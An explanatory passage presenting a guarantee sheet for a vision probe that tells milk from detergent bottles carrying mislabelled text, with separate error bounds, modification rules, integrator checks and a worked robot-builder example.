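| Inputs covered | Sharp colour photographs of one bottle of milk or detergent, indoors with the lights on. The bottle fills at least a quarter of the picture and may carry the wrong word, printed or handwritten in English. |
| Inputs not covered | Several bottles, dim light, other languages, and images that an attacker has altered digitally. |
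| Guarantee | A fixed probe, supplied with the sheet, mistakes detergent marked MILK for milk in at most 0.8% of such photographs. It mistakes milk marked DETERGENT for detergent in at most 4%. |
| Strength of evidence | Measured on a random sample, not proved for every image. The probe made 6 errors on 1,500 photographs of detergent and 45 on 1,500 of milk. Each limit has 95% confidence. |
| Permitted modifications | None without a new test. Fine-tuning, learned prompts, storing the weights with fewer bits, and using another layer all count as modifications. |
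| Test after a modification | Run the supplied probe on the same 3,000 photographs and compare both error rates with the limits above. |
| Checks left to the integrator | Confirm that the robot's own pictures fit the description of the inputs. Test whether the complete robot fetches the right bottle when the probe is correct. Decide what the robot should do with inputs that the sheet doesn't cover. |

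The sheet gives the two error rates separately because they have different consequences. A robot that mistakes milk for detergent leaves someone without milk, but one that mistakes detergent for milk could poison them. A single accuracy of 98.3% would hide this difference.

The guarantee also refers to a probe with fixed weights instead of a feature labelled "MILK". People can run the probe and count its errors without agreeing on what a feature means. But the robot might not use the information the probe reads, so the integrator still has to test the complete system.

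Suppose a builder uses the encoder unchanged, and the robot's pictures resemble the ones in the test. The builder finds, with 95% confidence, that when the probe is right, the robot fetches marked detergent as milk at most 1% of the time. Adding the probe's own failure limit of 0.8% gives a limit of 1.8% for all marked detergent, with at least 90% confidence. That is probably too high for a kitchen, but the builder now knows that improving the encoder alone can't remove the 1% that comes from the rest of the robot.

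Suppose the builder then fine-tunes the encoder to make the robot more dexterous and repeats the supplied test. This time the probe misclassifies 40 of the 1,500 marked detergent bottles (2.7%) as milk, so the original guarantee no longer holds. The builder could return to the original encoder and accept clumsier movements, or add a barcode scanner that stops the robot from delivering detergent regardless of what the encoder's vectors contain.
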